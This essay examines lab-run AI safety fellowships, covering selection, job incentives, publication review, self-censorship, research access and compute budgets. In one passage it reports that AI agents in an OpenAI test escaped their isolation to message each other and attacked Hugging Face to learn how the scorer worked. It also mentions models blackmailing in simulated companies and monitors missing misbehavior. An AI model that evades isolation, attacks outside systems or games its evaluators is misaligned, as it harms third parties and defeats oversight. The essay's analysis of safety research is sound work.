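Anthropic's fellowship is said to accept about 1.6 percent of applicants. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, repeats the figure and credits a guide on the forum LessWrong. The guide, *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, reports 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications in fall 2025 and correctly gives the acceptance rate as "at most 1.6%". An earlier Virginia Tech news item about one of the 32, *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025), gives the same numbers and describes the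 group as the second cohort.

The acceptance rate of about 1.6 percent for fall 2025 comes from one fellow's university, which probably got it from the student or an acceptance letter. Anthropic does not appear to have published it. The figure covers a single cohort. Anthropic has since taken its total past 200 fellows, and the rate may have risen or fallen, depending on whether places or applicants grew faster. The figure can be cited as one university's report for fall 2025, but not as the program's current rate.

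For comparison, the *Roadmap* puts the acceptance rate at about 5 percent for MATS in summer 2026 and about 20 percent for people who apply to several projects at SPAR, which is part-time and unpaid. All of these programs reject most applicants, so a low rate doesn't show that a lab is screening for loyalty.

A low acceptance rate makes it easier to screen out critics without lowering quality. Suppose one in ten of the 2,000 applicants was fully qualified, and a quarter of those 200 were critics of the labs. The company could fill all 32 places from the other 150, with no drop in quality for outsiders to notice. A program that struggled to fill its places would have to accept good critics or leave places empty.

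### How the chance of a job can make a fellow careful

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 40 percent of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, it reported that over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts "subsequently joined" Anthropic to work full-time on safety. The difference does not show that hiring fell, because the first figure counts offers and the second counts people who took jobs, and several cohorts finished in between. Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to calculate what share of offers fellows accepted.

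The earlier figure may also rest on very few people. The second cohort was due to start in October 2025, with extended fellowships running until late April 2026, so in January Anthropic knew the full outcome mainly for the pilot. It had planned 10 to 15 places for the pilot, and over 40 percent of 15 people could be as few as seven. The later figure should be more reliable because it covers more cohorts, although Anthropic does not say how many fellows were in them.

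Either way, a fellow who arrives today has a realistic chance of a job at the company, and this can change her behavior without anyone giving her instructions. Mara, whose monitor missed 30 percent of misbehavior, guesses that she has a 35 percent chance of an offer if her paper is blunt and a 45 percent chance if it is gentler. If the job pays $100,000 a year more than her next-best option, the gentler paper adds $10,000 to her expected first-year income. (These numbers are invented too.) Her guess may be wrong, and her mentor may love blunt papers. But she can hardly ask whether honesty would hurt her prospects, so she acts on the guess.

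She then moves the miss rate from the title to the fourth page, adds a paragraph about the monitor's strengths, and uses her last two weeks to test a fix instead of looking for a worse failure. She makes each of these small decisions herself, and each is defensible as good scientific practice. The company has done nothing improper, and a journalist would find no email asking for the changes.

Fellows who do not want a job at Anthropic are only partly free of this pressure. The company says it has helped many other fellows find safety work at other organizations, but employers elsewhere will also want to hear from a fellow's mentor.

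Job prospects can also reward criticism. Safety teams need people who can find flaws, so a fellow who shows that a monitor fails has demonstrated the skill the team hires for. Evidently no one at Anthropic considered the blackmail and subliminal learning projects disloyal. Fellows are therefore probably least cautious about reporting flaws in models and most cautious about findings on the company's decisions, since no team is looking to hire people for those findings. A study could test this by comparing fellows who have a permanent post to return to with fellows who need a job. If those who need a job consistently describe similar failures in milder terms, or avoid certain topics, concern for their livelihood is a likely cause. Neither company has published such a comparison.

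### The case against joining a lab

Some critics advise people never to take a job at a frontier lab, even to work on safety. They argue that the labs mainly produce research that makes models more capable, and that no lab is on course to make a smarter-than-human system safe, so anyone who helps is bringing a catastrophe closer. They are right about what the labs mainly produce, and Anthropic's own fellowship now has projects for making Claude more capable. The rest is a forecast, and well-informed researchers disagree about it. Even someone who accepts the forecast still needs to know how one more safety researcher would change the odds of a catastrophe. A researcher who finds a flaw in a monitoring system might delay a release, or might help the company fix the flaw and release sooner.

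The critics also say that institutional pressure distorts what lab staff think, do and say, and that most safety work at labs ends up enabling or excusing the next, larger model. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly and was a breakthrough in making chatbots that sell. But a lab can use a published method no matter where its inventor worked, so the example counts against certain kinds of safety research more than against lab jobs.

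The claim about distorted thinking describes an influence effect, and the evidence for it is largely testimony from former staff. Their accounts have some value because they were there, but people who left unhappy are an unrepresentative sample. The critics also note that many of OpenAI's safety-minded employees have left. Those who left because they disagreed had kept their views, so their departure is a selection effect. It still leaves the company with fewer critics, which may matter most to an outsider.

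The critics dispute the usual reasons for joining a lab, such as the hope of raising the alarm from inside. They argue that junior staff rarely see the most sensitive information, that a whistleblower usually gets one chance, and that there may never be a single event clear enough to report. Their argument is persuasive, especially about fellows, who have little or no internal access and so will seldom have a secret to reveal.

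The critics are less convincing about training. They argue that anyone good enough for a lab to hire could already do good research elsewhere, and that labs offer little mentoring. That may be true of ordinary jobs, but a fellowship exists to provide mentoring. Anthropic's pilot promised weekly research meetings, and many fellows come from fields where nobody could have taught them this work.

The last reply is that if a careful person declines a place at the lab, somebody less careful will take it. The critics doubt that she could do much good there, and they point to policy groups and independent research organizations that need people. With some 60 applicants for each place in fall 2025, one refusal barely changed how much work the fellowship produced, but many refusals would change who did the work. If every critic in the hypothetical pool followed the advice to decline, the lab would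 end up with no critics without having rejected any. The advice can still be right, but only if those people find paid work checking the labs from outside.

### Pressure from staff

A few hundred people who are difficult to replace may be able to steer a lab, though one newcomer would find it hard. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, makes this case. An accomplished AI technologist once told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown but remains small, and standout researchers can earn $5 million or more a year. Staff at AI labs have opposed military contracts and asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own employer. When one lab's board dismissed the chief executive, staff there threatened to leave together and got him back.

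That last case is the clearest success, and its result was the return of a boss whom the board had removed. Employees who are hard to replace can push a company toward caution or away from it, depending on what they want, which depends partly on how they were selected. The commentary also concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, that leaders control the budgets, and that people who resign are replaced by others who often have similar ideas.

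Fellows have much less of the protection that comes from being hard to replace. A company that receives 2,000 applications for 32 places can quickly replace a fellow it considers troublesome, or simply let the term run out. Fellows would gain this leverage only if the company hired them and they became hard to replace, by which time they would have passed through every stage of selection.

The largest recent example of collective action is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026. On the first day it had 1,134 signatories, all working at companies that build frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The next day it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories ask the US government to help build tools that could slow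 AI development if necessary. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, and the signatories disagree among themselves (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

The statement shows that concern about the speed of development is common inside the labs, so selection has plainly not removed everyone who worries. It is weaker evidence that staff can press their employers, because few people risk their careers by signing something their boss has signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement. OpenAI responded with a company statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that supported developing such tools.

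Even so, many signatories withheld their names. A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, who make up nearly a quarter of the total. Some may dislike publicity, and others may have worried about colleagues or future employers. If people with permanent jobs worry about signing such a mild text, a fellow on a four-month term has more reason to.

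An earlier letter from 2026 was a harder test, because the signatories opposed something their employers might do. In "We Will Not Be Divided", hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Anthropic had rejected those terms. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept them, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted at the time. The letter shows that staff will speak against their employers' apparent course even when a large contract is at stake, but it doesn't show that they can change that course.

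Researchers may also lose leverage. The July statement says the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, researchers will become easier to replace, and their threats to resign will worry managers less.

### Speaking after leaving

People who leave a lab can criticize it only if their contracts allow it. In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which bar them from criticizing the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologized, removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the company had made the same promise to them. The episode is a fair reason to read any contract closely, but the agreements covered departing employees rather than fellows.

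Ordinary confidentiality duties still apply, but a California act in force since January 2026 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The act may well not cover fellows. In the August 2025 round, a staffing partner employed them rather than Anthropic, so a fellow's protection may depend on which company her contract names as her employer.

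## What company review does to publication

That contract may also give the company some control over what the fellow publishes. In publication review, a company examines a paper before release and can approve, delay, change or stop it. Some of the reasons for review would persuade even strong critics of the labs, while others mainly serve the company.

### Why companies review papers

Anthropic reports that AI agents its fellows built to attack blockchain contracts discovered two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to anyone who could fix them. If the fellows had published every detail immediately, thieves could have exploited the flaws before anyone fixed them, so a reviewer who asks for a few weeks' delay in such a case protects the public. Other reasons for delay are less clearly in the public interest, and a reviewer can give any of them when the real concern is something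 else.

| Reason | What a reviewer looks for | Whom it serves | How it can serve as cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | attack recipes, unrepaired flaws, help with weapons | mainly the public | a reviewer cites the danger when the real worry is that the company's safeguards failed |
| Security | details of how the company protects its models and data | the company and the public, since a thief could strip a stolen model of its safeguards | outsiders cannot see the evidence, so they cannot test the claim |
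| Trade secrets | training methods, plans for products | mainly the company | a reviewer calls a poor result confidential although it reveals no method |
| Accuracy | errors, missing evidence, overstated claims | readers, if reviewers are equally strict with every paper | a reviewer who dislikes the conclusion attacks the method |
| Reputation | findings or wording that make the company look bad | the company | a reviewer complains about tone to avoid mentioning a secret product |

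A single result can raise two of these concerns at once. In Mara's test, a list of the cases the monitor missed would show an attacker how to get past it, so a reviewer could in good faith ask her to withhold the list until engineers have fixed the monitor. The 30 percent miss rate gives an attacker very little help, but it embarrasses the company. If the reviewer asks her to remove both on security grounds, the reviewer is probably also trying to protect the company's reputation.

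Mara can ask whether a smaller cut would remove the danger. It would also help to know whether the reviewer would have objected to the same details in a paper with a flattering result. To find out, she would need to see how the company treated other people's papers, which usually only the reviewers and a few managers know.

Reviewers can bias the published record without lying. A person who dislikes a conclusion reads the method more closely, and a close reader will find faults in most papers. If reviewers read unwelcome papers this closely and approve welcome ones with less scrutiny, the published papers will favor the company even if every objection is correct. Authors have their own bias, since a researcher whose weak paper fails review may prefer to call the rejection censorship.

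### From approval to self-censorship

Suppose Mara's contract required the company's consent to publish, instead of letting her publish freely. The company could approve the paper as she wrote it. It could delay the paper by six months, until after her term had ended and perhaps after it had replaced the monitor and could dismiss the finding as old. It could alter the paper, even if only by changing "misses 30 percent of misbehavior" to "catches 70 percent", which is equally true. Or it could refuse to let her publish, and confidentiality rules might prevent her from even mentioning the paper. Mara might also expect a dispute and write a different paper, or none. This self-censorship can happen even at a company whose reviewers have never refused anything.

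Outsiders can sometimes spot a delay from the dates on a paper, but they learn of an alteration or a refusal only if someone leaks a draft or talks to a reporter. Even the reviewers can't count the papers that researchers decided not to write because of review. The public record therefore consists largely of disputes that ended with someone leaving, and it doesn't show how many papers passed review without trouble.

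The researchers in the disputes at Google and OpenAI were employees, and there seems to have been no comparable public dispute over a fellow's paper. Their experience still matters to fellows, who often co-author papers with their mentors. A mentor is usually an employee and probably needs the company's approval to publish, whatever the fellow's own contract allows.

### Google

The best-known dispute dates from December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper warned about the environmental cost of large language models, the prejudice they absorb from their training text, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent output for understanding. Google asked Gebru to withdraw it or take the Google authors' names off. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't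 meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave accuracy as the reason. He told staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks for review, and that the paper left out recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru's paper to a stricter standard than others. Dean may still have been right about the gaps, but authors can fill such gaps in a revision, so they are a weak reason to demand a paper's withdrawal.

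The paper appeared at a conference in March 2021 despite the refusal, and the quarrel probably brought it many more readers. But Gebru lost her job, which other employees will have noticed.

Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems, the kind of software that picks the next video on YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Readers of the finished paper could not have told which sentences the researchers had changed.

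By 2025, competition had become a more prominent reason for holding back papers. In April of that year the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Google researchers published the design behind today's chatbots in 2017 and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it, so Google has an obvious commercial motive. But three former researchers said the company was also reluctant to release papers that made its own model, Gemini, look worse than its rivals.

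One current employee told the newspaper that Google DeepMind had stopped a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said the company had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. If both accounts are right, the company withheld safety information about a competitor's product as well as its own to protect its reputation. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses, and said it publishes them after giving the developer a chance to fix the problems. This person also said the new rules helped researchers, who had been frustrated by spending time on work that would never get approval. But researchers who learn early which papers will be refused stop writing them, so the company has fewer to refuse.

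### OpenAI

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left in October 2024 and gave publication review as one of his reasons. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he explained that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". His account is unusually good evidence because he put his name to it and did not oppose review itself. In the same post, he called some limits on publication in industry reasonable and said he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy.

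Having many reviewers can delay a paper even if nobody refuses it, and Brundage did not single out one culprit or one blocked paper. If six people read a paper one after another and each takes a week, it waits six weeks, which is more than a third of a four-month fellowship.

The complaints from OpenAI's economists are more specific, but most of the people making them are anonymous. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. According to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four people familiar with the matter told WIRED that this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, he reportedly described a growing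 tension between rigorous analysis and serving as the company's de facto advocacy arm.

OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope. After Cunningham left, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but that, as the leading actor in AI, it was also expected to "build the solutions." The team's reporting lines give the complaint some support. According to Gizmodo, the economists' work came under Aaron Chatterji, who reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control. Researchers in that position can reasonably expect resistance to bad news, whether or not anyone has blocked a paper.

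Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED, so his reasons are publicly known only through other people. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) gives a somewhat different account, listing him among those who left because OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to its chatbot. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected that description and said foundational research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment. Both accounts of Cunningham's exit could be true. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

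The next reports concerned studies that may never have become papers. Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, wrote that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" research that could produce unflattering results. She attributed this to multiple sources and named five subjects:

- the environmental impact of AI
- the gender gap in the use of ChatGPT
- the gap between its use in cities and in the countryside
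- the way ChatGPT guides users' decisions about their careers
- long-run economic forecasting

New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026) records that the essay first appeared in The New York Times on April 30, 2026, as *The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night*.

An employee who had worked with Lehane told Sun that whenever someone wrote a paper about a negative aspect of AI, Lehane would say that OpenAI would not release a problem until it had a solution. Lehane, however, said he wanted the economists on his team to inform public policy instead of doing "niche" academic research. He told Sun, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics."

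Some retellings are harsher than Sun's original wording. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, wrote that Lehane "killed or sidelined" the projects, and inferred that OpenAI had made long-run forecasts and kept them to itself. But a manager can deprioritize a study before anyone has collected data, and then there is no finding to suppress. Saunders conceded that long-run forecasts about such a new technology may be premature, so a manager could have had a good reason to drop at least one of the five projects.

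The alleged rule about solutions makes sense for the flaws in the blockchain contracts, because thieves could exploit them until somebody repaired them. Nobody can exploit a gender gap in the same way. A government or university may be better placed than OpenAI to respond to the gap, but only if it knows the gap exists. Some findings, such as a forecast of heavy job losses, may have no solution that a company can offer, and for those the rule would prevent publication rather than delay it.

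OpenAI does publish some unwelcome results. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's latest economic research had found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee, though Fortune considered the finding "buried". Two of the five authors were academics whom OpenAI had paid, and the other three were its employees. University names on a paper therefore don't prove that anyone outside the company could have insisted on publishing it. In June, OpenAI (2026) launched an Economic Research Exchange for outside researchers, which could make unwelcome findings harder to hold back if participants have the right to publish without the company's consent.

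Sun found Anthropic's research teams less afraid to report bad news. In January 2026 the company published a paper showing that a small but growing share of Claude's users let it make very personal decisions for them, and that many later regretted it. In an Anthropic experiment, junior engineers who relied on AI coding tools did not finish their tasks much faster and understood their work less well. Saunders reasonably objected that Anthropic's brand depends partly on publishing bad results, so such papers may hurt it less than they would hurt a competitor. Even so, the contrast suggests that companies can choose how strictly to review research.

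Staff may also become cautious because of what happens to their colleagues. Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said all three had repeatedly violated its policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns.

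The dispute was about handling information, not about a paper. Outsiders cannot settle it because the evidence is confidential. The three researchers warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong cannot tell how much contact with outside researchers is safe, and many will choose to have less.

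Some people adjust their work before a company has any authority over them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Sun said that a friend doing a computer science doctorate at Berkeley had reported that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and take jobs at AI labs, and had chosen dissertation research that would help them get hired. This is one student's impression of one cohort, and a student may pick a topic that labs like without avoiding one that they dislike. If the pattern is common, though, a lab that never refuses a paper can still affect what outside researchers write.

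### What Anthropic's publication rate can tell an applicant

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains publication review in its call for applications. The rules would normally be in the agreement that fellows sign, which neither call includes. They may not be public anywhere, so an applicant should ask for them before accepting a place.

Applicants who can't see the terms may look to the publication rate. Anthropic at first said that "over 80%" of earlier fellows had published, and later attributed that figure to a single cohort. Its latest figure is over 65 percent of the 200 or more fellows so far, which means that as many as 70 or so have published nothing from their fellowship. The latest count is also fairly generous, because Anthropic's examples of published work include software tools and a benchmark as well as papers.

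The fall from 80 to 65 percent is probably less serious than it looks. Suppose that 50 of 200 fellows finished only recently and that 20 percent of them have published so far, compared with 80 percent of the other 150. Then 130 of the 200, or 65 percent, have published, although the program is as productive as before. Projects also fail for ordinary reasons, such as an experiment that shows nothing of interest, another group publishing the same idea first, or a fellow starting a new job and never finishing the draft. Other papers may be waiting for a conference's decision or for someone to fix a flaw that the paper describes. Anthropic does not say how many papers are missing for each of these reasons, or whether its reviewers stopped any.

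A higher publication rate would not rule out selective blocking either. In a hypothetical case, fellows finish 100 papers, 30 of them unfavorable to the sponsor. The company blocks half of the unfavorable papers and approves all the others. It still publishes 85 papers, but the unfavorable share falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent (15 ÷ 85). The table compares this with other ways of losing 15 papers.

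| What happens | Papers finished | Papers published | Publication rate | Unfavorable share of published papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company approves everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 30% |
| The company blocks half of the unfavorable papers | 100 | 85 | 85% | 18% |
| The company blocks 15 papers without regard to their results | 100 | 85 | 85% | about 30% |
| Fellows abandon 15 unfavorable papers before finishing them | 85 | 85 | 100% | 18% |

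A publication rate cannot reveal whether unfavorable papers are being held back, because an impartial reviewer and a biased one can both produce a rate of 85 percent. When fellows censor themselves, the company can truthfully report that it has published every finished paper, even though the share of published papers that are unfavorable is the same 18 percent as it would be with a biased reviewer. Counting the unfavorable papers doesn't help much, because an outsider who finds 18 percent can't tell that it should have been 30. To know that, an outsider would need a list of all the projects that fellows began and what became of each.

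Alteration is even harder to detect. If the company let all 100 papers through but persuaded researchers to soften the conclusions of 15, a complete list of projects would not reveal the changes. An outsider would have to compare the drafts with the published versions.

### What happened in drug research

Medicine has had such lists for some drugs, because American companies must report their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they seek approval. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's records to check which of 74 antidepressant trials were published in medical journals.

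| The FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in agreement with it | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94 percent of the published trials (48 of 51) appeared positive, while the FDA judged 51 percent of all the trials positive. Unpublished trials account for part of the difference, and trials published in altered form account for the rest. Journals published 69 percent of the trials, which is close to Anthropic's rate for its fellows. This similarity is not evidence of bias at Anthropic, but it shows that severe bias can exist at a publication rate like this. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the unpublished trials or the journals had rejected them.

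The broadest measurement comes from Cochrane, a nonprofit network that combines the results of medical studies. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The evidence on harmful side effects was too imprecise to show whether the two groups differed (ratio 1.37, interval 0.64 to 2.93).

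The sponsored studies were no worse than the others by the usual standards. Random assignment and follow-up were about as good, and blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, was somewhat better. So a careful reader of one sponsored study would often have found nothing wrong with it. But the conclusions agreed with the results less often than in independent studies, which suggests that some authors described their data too favorably.

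The review could not isolate the effect of holding papers back, because companies can also get good results by comparing a drug with a weak competitor or by testing only drugs they already expect to work. In the example of the 100 fellows' papers, blocking half of the unfavorable ones raises the favorable share from 70 to 82 percent, a ratio of only 1.18. To reach 1.27 by blocking alone, the company would have to stop about 21 of the 30 unfavorable papers.

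The figure of 1.27 shouldn't be carried over to AI safety fellowships. The sponsor of a drug trial clearly wants to find that the drug works. A lab's interests are less clear, since a finding such as the blackmail result can embarrass the industry and still help the lab. A fellow's paper will also seldom decide whether a lab releases a model, whereas a single trial can decide whether a drug reaches the market.

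Outsiders can also check a fellow's work more easily than a drug trial. A trial may need thousands of patients, several years and a compound that the company owns, while a university group could repeat many fellows' experiments in a few months if it thought of the same question. Outsiders can't do this when the finding depends on something only the lab has, such as an unreleased model or the logs of its own monitor.

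## How much lab access the research needs

The main defense of lab-run fellowships, the access argument, is that some safety research depends on things only a lab has. Its defenders reason that some safety problems arise only in the strongest models, which outsiders cannot study fully because companies sell the models' answers but keep the models, the training data and the logs to themselves. Fellowships give researchers access to these. If all of this is true, some loss of independence may be acceptable for research that could not happen otherwise.

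Lab access is a reason for a lab to run the fellowship only if a fellow's project needs that access and the program provides it. A fellow can measure how often a released model refuses requests without the lab's help, even if the lab keeps its next model secret. If a project does need the next model, API credits alone aren't enough.

The best recent evidence that some problems arise only inside a lab comes from a test of hacking skill that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with tens of thousands of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The models included an unreleased one that OpenAI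 calls "highly persistent", and few outsiders could afford to run so many agents.

Plenty of other safety research doesn't need the newest model. The fellows who found blackmail in simulated companies saw it in models from several developers. A problem that first appears in a lab's best model may also turn up months later in models that anyone can use. Lab access therefore mainly lets researchers find problems earlier, which matters most when a warning has to come before a release.

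### Five levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from having a customer account to working alongside the engineers who train the next model. In the table, to fine-tune a model is to train it further on chosen examples, activations are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and a reasoning trace is the text it generates to work through a problem before answering.

| Level | What a researcher can do | A question that needs it | A question that does not |
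|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | send requests and read the answers | How easily can a user get a released model to ignore its safeguards? | Can a training method guarantee honesty, at least in theory? |
| Fine-tuning | change the model's behavior with new examples | Can a customer train the safeguards away? | Does the model, as sold, refuse dangerous requests? |
| Open weights and activations | download the parameters, then read or alter the activations | Which internal steps produced a false answer? | How often does the model give false answers? |
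| Full reasoning traces | read everything the model wrote before it answered | Does a model that cheats first plan the cheating in writing? | Did the model cheat? |
| Unreleased models and training runs | test a model before customers get it and inspect how the company trained it | Did training reward the company's next model for cheating? | Can a small model learn to cheat if the reward allows it? |

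Open-weight models are an exception to this order, because anyone who downloads one gets its parameters, activations and full reasoning together, without needing permission. However, these models are usually weaker than the best closed ones. With closed models, outsiders often have to negotiate for access to the raw reasoning, as the nonprofit research lab Transluce did with OpenAI and described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

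Some questions can't be answered with access to a model alone, however deep that access is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, outsiders investigating an incident like the one in July would need, among other things, to interview staff, read complete transcripts, rerun the models involved, and search the training data for similar behavior. Someone studying how a company decided to release a model would need interviews and internal documents far more than the parameters.

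Mara could run her monitor test at several of these levels, and each would support a different conclusion. With API credits, she could build a similar monitor and show that monitors of this type miss 60 of 200 cases. With an open-weight model, she could find out whether a monitor that also reads activations misses fewer. But to say that the company misses 30 percent of misbehavior, she would need the monitor its engineers run, with their settings. Under the fellowships' published terms, she would probably be testing a copy, and the company could reply that its own monitor works better.

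Outsiders have already done the version of her project that needs internal access. In March 2026, a METR staff member finished three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found several new vulnerabilities. These testers worked for nonprofits, yet they saw more of the labs' real defenses than the fellowships' published terms guarantee any fellow.

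### What the fellowships supply instead

By their own descriptions, the two main programs mostly do not provide the access that the argument depends on. OpenAI rules it out. Anthropic tells applicants that fellows will "primarily use external infrastructure", which leaves room for exceptions. A mentor could perhaps run an occasional experiment on an internal model for a fellow.

The companies have a reasonable motive for denying fellows access, because each additional person with access increases the risk that secrets will leak. Anthropic has taken in more than 200 fellows, most of whom did not stay. Even specialist organizations have security problems. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

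That leaves money, mentoring, know-how that nobody has written down, and a mentor who can bring a result into the company. The know-how could be very useful, because readers can seldom learn from published papers which ideas a team tried and dropped, or which failures trouble engineers in daily use. Suppose Mara plans to spend six weeks on a monitoring method that her mentor's team abandoned last year. One conversation could save her more than a third of her term, and the mentor might not have to reveal anything confidential. Former lab staff can pass on much of this know-how at outside programs, but their knowledge of a company's current systems soon goes out of date.

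The best argument for having a mentor inside the company is the fellow's method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks, which Anthropic considers a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards. If the company is right, a newcomer's project now helps protect a product that many people use.

The research probably needed little that outsiders lack. A university student could collect a few known attacks, train a filter on them and test it against variations on a public model. But to put the filter into service, somebody had to know that Anthropic needed such a defense, persuade colleagues to try it, check that it didn't block too many harmless requests, and fit it into the company's systems. An employee could do all of this, while a student who published the same method might never have heard from the company.

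This example comes from a text meant to attract applicants, and Anthropic does not say how much protection the method adds. Companies also adopt ideas from published papers, so Anthropic might have used the method even if an outsider had invented it. Still, the example shows a benefit that foundations and universities would find hard to match. The benefit is greatest when the company wants the result, such as a new filter that a mentor can hand to the safeguards team. If Mara found that managers had broken a promise, there might be no team to receive her report.

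A fellow's connection to the lab also depends on their mentor continuing to work there. Constellation listed Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, as mentors taking part through OpenAI's fellowship. OpenAI fired them about two weeks after the fellowship's first cohort began. It isn't public whether either was supervising a fellow at the time, but a fellow who lost a mentor this way would also have lost their main route into the company.

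### What the compute budget buys

Outside programs now offer about as much compute money per month as the two labs do.

| Program | Compute per month | Length | Total per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safety fellows | about $15,000 | 4 months | about $60,000 |
| OpenAI, first cohort | up to $15,000 | nearly 5 months | up to about $71,000 |
| Astra, empirical fellows | about $15,000 | 5 months | about $75,000 |
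| MATS, summer 2026 | about $4,300 | 12 weeks | $12,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $8,000 | 10 weeks | about $18,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical tracks | up to $16,000 | 12 weeks | up to about $44,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, other tracks | up to $8,000 | 12 weeks | up to about $22,000 |

Larkin puts the MATS budget for winter 2027 at $2,000 a week, or $24,000 over the program. That is close to the $8,000 a month (about $1,850 a week) MATS offered in autumn 2026, but MATS advertises up to $16,000 a month (about $3,700 a week) on its technical tracks for the winter cohort. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow $12,000 for the full 12 weeks. A comparison using the summer figure would make the labs look far more generous than outside programs, and it would be wrong within a year.

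Most of the remaining difference in totals comes from program length. Some MATS fellows can stay for another 6 or 12 months, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. MATS also runs a residency of 6 to 24 months for more experienced researchers, with no preset limit on compute.

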